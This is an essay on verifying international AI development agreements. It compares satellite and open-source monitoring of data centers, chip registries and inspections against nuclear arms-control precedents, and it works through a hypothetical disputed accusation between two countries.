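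Building the plant was not itself a violation, because the rules Iran then followed required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Inspectors found the violations after they had access. Iran had not reported a shipment of uranium it imported in 1991. It had also renovated a Tehran workshop before letting inspectors take samples there, but the samples contained particles of enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted testing centrifuges with uranium at the workshop.

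The same opposition group was wrong in 2015, when it announced a secret enrichment site under Tehran and published a photograph of what it called a radiation-proof door. Outside researchers discredited the claim with public evidence. They traced the photograph to the website of an Iranian company that sells safes, and found that the alleged enrichment site apparently belonged to a firm making identity documents. Both tips deserved a check, because anyone who judged the second by the group's success in 2002 would have believed it.

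After Iraq's secret program was discovered in 1991, the agency's members gave inspectors broader rights. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, requires states that accept it to declare much more, including factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate states' declarations and plan inspections. Its analysts also search news, scientific papers and trade data.

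The agency distinguishes between a *correct* declaration, in which everything listed is accurate, and a *complete* one, which leaves nothing out. Satellite images help most with checking correctness. To check completeness, analysts must search for unlisted sites, and they miss many of them.

Even good evidence may not lead to an inspection. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's samples from North Korea didn't fit the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the agency showed its governing board American satellite photographs of North Korea hiding a suspected waste site, and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs convinced the board, but no inspection established what was at the site.

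### Keeping the view open

The 1972 American-Soviet arms agreements protected each side's satellites from interference and banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification, with an exception for existing construction practices. The exception soon became relevant when the Soviet Union complained that its satellites couldn't see into missile silos because the United States was putting shelters over them while it worked on them. The two governments discussed this privately in a commission they had set up for such disputes, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

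An AI agreement would need a similar clause, and it would have to cover commercial satellites and map platforms too, since governments can pressure the companies that run them. It could forbid parties to alter published images of each other's data centers or to build covers only to hide cooling equipment. But operators also put chillers indoors to reduce noise, so the parties would need a commission where they could discuss disputes about intent. The American-Chinese AI dialogue could grow into such a commission, though according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement.

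Satellites have proved a treaty violation when the rule was about something visible. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials didn't dispute that it existed but said it was for tracking objects in space. They kept to that story after American congressmen visited in 1987, and admitted the violation in 1989. The dispute lasted six years even though the radar was visible to satellites.

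*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes giving satellites a larger role in checking nuclear limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Russia opposes inspections on its territory. The two countries kept to an earlier agreement, SALT II, until 1986 without inspections. In January 2025 the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits, although no inspector had visited for at least two years.

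Morić and Korda recommend *cooperative technical means*, steps each side takes to help the other's satellites see more. The inspecting country would pick a silo and a time, and the other would open the silo's door as a satellite passed. To let satellites count warheads, a crew would remove the missile's nose cover. The satellite couldn't distinguish a real warhead from a dummy, but the count would set an upper limit on the number of real ones. Commercial images may not be sharp enough for these checks. In one picture of a submarine, the bumps inside the open launch tubes could have been missile canisters or protective seals.

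Some of these ideas would transfer to data centers. For warhead storage sites, Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the access roads, because a truck would displace them and radar satellites could detect the change. Chains outside a data center would show whether trucks had come, but not what they carried. A government that had agreed to shut down a site could let thermal satellites confirm that the cooling plant was cold, one of the few facts about a data center's activity that satellites can check well.

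New START also counted every heavy bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it carried. An AI agreement could likewise count every megawatt of IT power as about 1,230 H100-equivalents, the density of the first building at Abilene. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then be a limit of about 81 MW, and the parties would not have to agree on which chips were inside. The rule would be unfair to owners of older chips, would need revising with each new generation, and would do little for buildings without visible cooling. Monitors' power estimates could still be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so the rule would be better at catching a government several times over the limit than one slightly over it.

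### What the AI proposals ask of open sources

Researchers who have designed verification systems for AI mostly treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to a main system, but they disagree about what that system should be.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods of checking compliance by whose permission they need. A country can use satellites, customs data, financial records, energy monitoring and whistleblowers without the suspect's consent. Inspections require that consent, and tracking devices in chips require the chipmakers' cooperation. The researchers think infrared satellites are especially promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask, but they also list ways to hide it, such as pumping it into a large body of water.

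*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, whereas a secret site with 5,000 H100s could be hard to find because it needs only about 6 MW, as much electricity as some 5,500 American homes. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, then return to check random samples and leave cameras to show whether anyone moved the chips. Searching might still work for secret sites with more than 50,000 chips, according to the report.

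Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that satellites and spying can't reliably show this either, because almost any AI chip can run almost any calculation. Harack and colleagues suggest that devices in a data center's network record a *cryptographic commitment* to the data that passes through, a short code that reveals nothing about the data but can later prove that nobody has changed it. The operator would afterward give the data to a neutral data center that both countries had built and guarded. Software there would check the data against the rules and release only the result. They think a few years of serious work could make this possible.

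This system would also let an innocent government clear itself, which no satellite image can do. A chip registry would help in the same way. If a government could show where nearly all its chips were, an accusation that it had 20,000 more at a secret site would be much less plausible.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding plan. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 30 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁴, but only about 12 days to reach 10²². Open-source intelligence is one of several ways governments would locate existing chips, along with supply chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers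 and challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site it suspects.

| Proposal | Main method | Job of satellite images and open sources | What could start soonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A mix of ten methods | Finding undeclared data centers | Methods that need no consent |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Tracking chips from the factory | A secondary search for large secret sites | Inspections, cameras and a chip registry |
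| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Chip security features, monitoring devices and staff who report violations | Choosing suspect sites for inspection | Whistleblower programs and interviews |
| Harack and colleagues | Verified records of what chips compute | Showing a site's rough scale and catching gaps in declarations | Checks that rely on staff |
| Scher and colleagues | Training limits and monitored chips | One of several ways to find existing chips | Inspectors with continuing access to chips |

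American, Chinese and other researchers published the newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on November 24. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Open sources don't have a separate heading, though they could support oversight. The paper's authorship may matter as much as its contents, because neither government is likely to accept a system that only the other side's experts understand.

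These researchers mostly consider deception by a cheater. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs, shell companies and chips that report a false location, but none of their evasion techniques involves framing an innocent country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that financial documents can be forged, though forgery is harder when employees can report it. Harack and colleagues come closest to considering deception by an accuser when they warn that a state could demand a challenge inspection for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Forged evidence would make such a demand look justified.

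Whistleblower programs have a similar weakness. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and three people shared $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch. Rewards that large would also attract false claims, so it would be important to pay only after an inspection had confirmed the information. A real project has many potential informants. OpenAI's GPT-4 report names 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini report names 1,254. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that these numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

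### A disputed accusation

Suppose Country A and Country B have agreed to declare every data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. A research group in Country A publishes a satellite image of 18 large chillers beside a warehouse that Country B hasn't declared. At about 1.65 MW each, the chillers could cool roughly 20,000 H100s. Country A's intelligence service has also intercepted a telephone call about the site, and a contractor has sent Country A's embassy a photograph of server racks. Country A accuses Country B of a violation.

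Country A can share the satellite image and buy new ones from companies in other countries. It won't want to publish the call, because Country B would learn which telephone line it was tapping, or the photograph, which might identify the contractor. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. The public therefore sees only part of the case, and at most a few foreign officials see the rest.

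Country B replies that the evidence is fake. This could mean that somebody added the chillers to the image, that the contractor doesn't exist, or that the chillers are real but cool a frozen-food warehouse. The commission that handles disputes should ask which of these Country B means, because each claim needs a different check.

If Country B says there are no chillers, an agreed satellite pass can settle the matter within days. The commission would choose two satellite companies from countries outside the dispute and buy the images directly from them, and Country B would promise not to cover the site. Country B might remove the chillers first, but each weighs many tons and stands on a fixed base with pipes. Images taken before the accusation would also help, particularly if several companies had photographed the site.

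New images can test the denial without relying on the call or the contractor. If they show 18 chillers, they publicly disprove the denial. If they and the archive show bare ground, the research group published a forgery and Country A owes an explanation.

If Country B says that the building stores frozen food, satellites are much less useful, because a cold store may look the same on a thermal image. Somebody has to go inside. Harack and colleagues think that inspections of AI hardware should be fairly easy to accept, because inspectors walking through a data center would see little beyond what they came to check, such as the layout, the equipment and its connections. An inspector could tell servers from frozen food without seeing any code.

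An inspection could fail if it gives the host time to remove the chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kg, so servers holding 20,000 H100s would weigh about 325 metric tons, and Country B could remove them in a few dozen truckloads. New START gave Russia an hour after an inspection was announced to lock down the base, and Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough to drive mobile missile launchers away. An AI agreement should therefore ban traffic at the site from the moment an inspection is requested, and satellites could watch for violations. Even if the servers were gone, inspectors would probably find the power cables, pipes and marks on the floor.

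Country B might refuse the inspection, either because it is hiding a data center or because the building contains something else it has a right to keep secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Everyone can see a refusal, and a forger can't fake one if the government is willing to allow the inspection.

### Acting on a false alarm or ignoring a true one

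The harm from a false alarm depends on how monitors respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses in order of severity: a request for clarification, a closer investigation, more intrusive checks, an emergency pause in computing and partial penalties. A request for clarification does almost no harm. A needless inspection costs some money and may reveal a few secrets. A pause costs more, since idling 100,000 H100s for two weeks at $2 an hour each would waste about $67 million. If the countries wrongly abandoned the agreement, both would lose everything they had gained from it.

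In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea first asked for $300 million for access. In May 1999, after the United States had promised more food aid, an American team found an unfinished, mostly empty tunnel complex. The false alarm was embarrassing, but the two countries kept talking. In 2003 the United States and Britain acted on another false alarm by invading Iraq, while inspectors there were still asking for more time.

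The harm from ignoring a true alarm depends on where the agreement sets its computing limit. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, 20,000 H100s would do 10²⁴ calculations in about a day and 10²⁶ in a little over three months. During a 108-hour wait for inspectors, the site could do about 4.6 × 10²⁴, which is more than four times the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft but less than 5 percent of a 10²⁶ limit. Monitors enforcing the higher limit could ask questions, order a satellite image and still arrive in time. Under the lower limit, inspectors could usually only establish what had already happened.

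Ignoring any cost of acting on a true alarm, monitors should act when:

chance that the alarm is true > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

*F* is the harm from acting on a false alarm, and *M* is the harm from ignoring a true one. If missing a violation would be 20 times as bad as a needless inspection, monitors should inspect whenever the chance of a violation exceeds about 5 percent. If wrongly leaving the agreement would be twice as bad as missing a violation, they should leave only if the chance exceeds 67 percent. In the earlier example, three sources that anyone could easily forge gave a 47 percent chance, which is more than enough to justify an inspection but not withdrawal.

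A forger could exploit such a low bar for inspections by planting evidence that sends inspectors to one innocent warehouse after another, using up a quota like New START's 18 inspections a year. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a country that abuses the right to an inspection may have to pay for it, and three-quarters of the members of the executive council can block a request they consider frivolous. No government demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so these safeguards have had no real test. Fear of making an embarrassing mistake may also have discouraged justified requests.

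### Starting now or waiting for access

Supporters of remote monitoring can point out that it needs nobody's permission and that it worked for the early nuclear agreements. Harack and colleagues note that before 1987, countries verified all limits on nuclear weapons by their own means. In 1993, satellites could still pass over North Korea even though it could keep inspectors out. Monitoring can also begin before an agreement exists, while sites that a government might later hide are still being built.

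Critics reply that missiles are a poor comparison. Morić and Korda argue that any nuclear buildup large enough to change the balance would show up in satellite images, even if a few hidden warheads didn't. The equivalent claim for AI holds only if a dangerous project needs a very large site. Monitors can't rule out sizable hidden sites, and a country could also break a training limit in a declared building.

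The critics are right that an agreement that relied on satellites to check a strict limit on training or a ban on a particular capability would reward the party most willing to cheat. Remote checks would work better for a rule against building new gigawatt sites or a promise to shut down particular ones, because a cheater would have to hide something very large. They could also support a slowdown among companies that already publish a lot about their data centers.

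Inspectors can't visit a place that nobody has identified, as Iraq's undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha showed. Even under a strong inspection system, they would need tips, images and trade records to know where to look, so building up open-source monitoring now would still be useful if governments later agreed to inspections.

An agreement monitored by satellite might delay inspections, because a government that dislikes them could offer it as a substitute and its rival might accept the easier deal. Meanwhile, AI chips would keep spreading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts working location devices inside chips at least two years away, whereas a registry of chips leaving the factories needs no new technology. Until governments set up a registry, investigators will have to trace each new chip through sales records, customs data and smuggling cases, which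 have already failed to account for many older chips.
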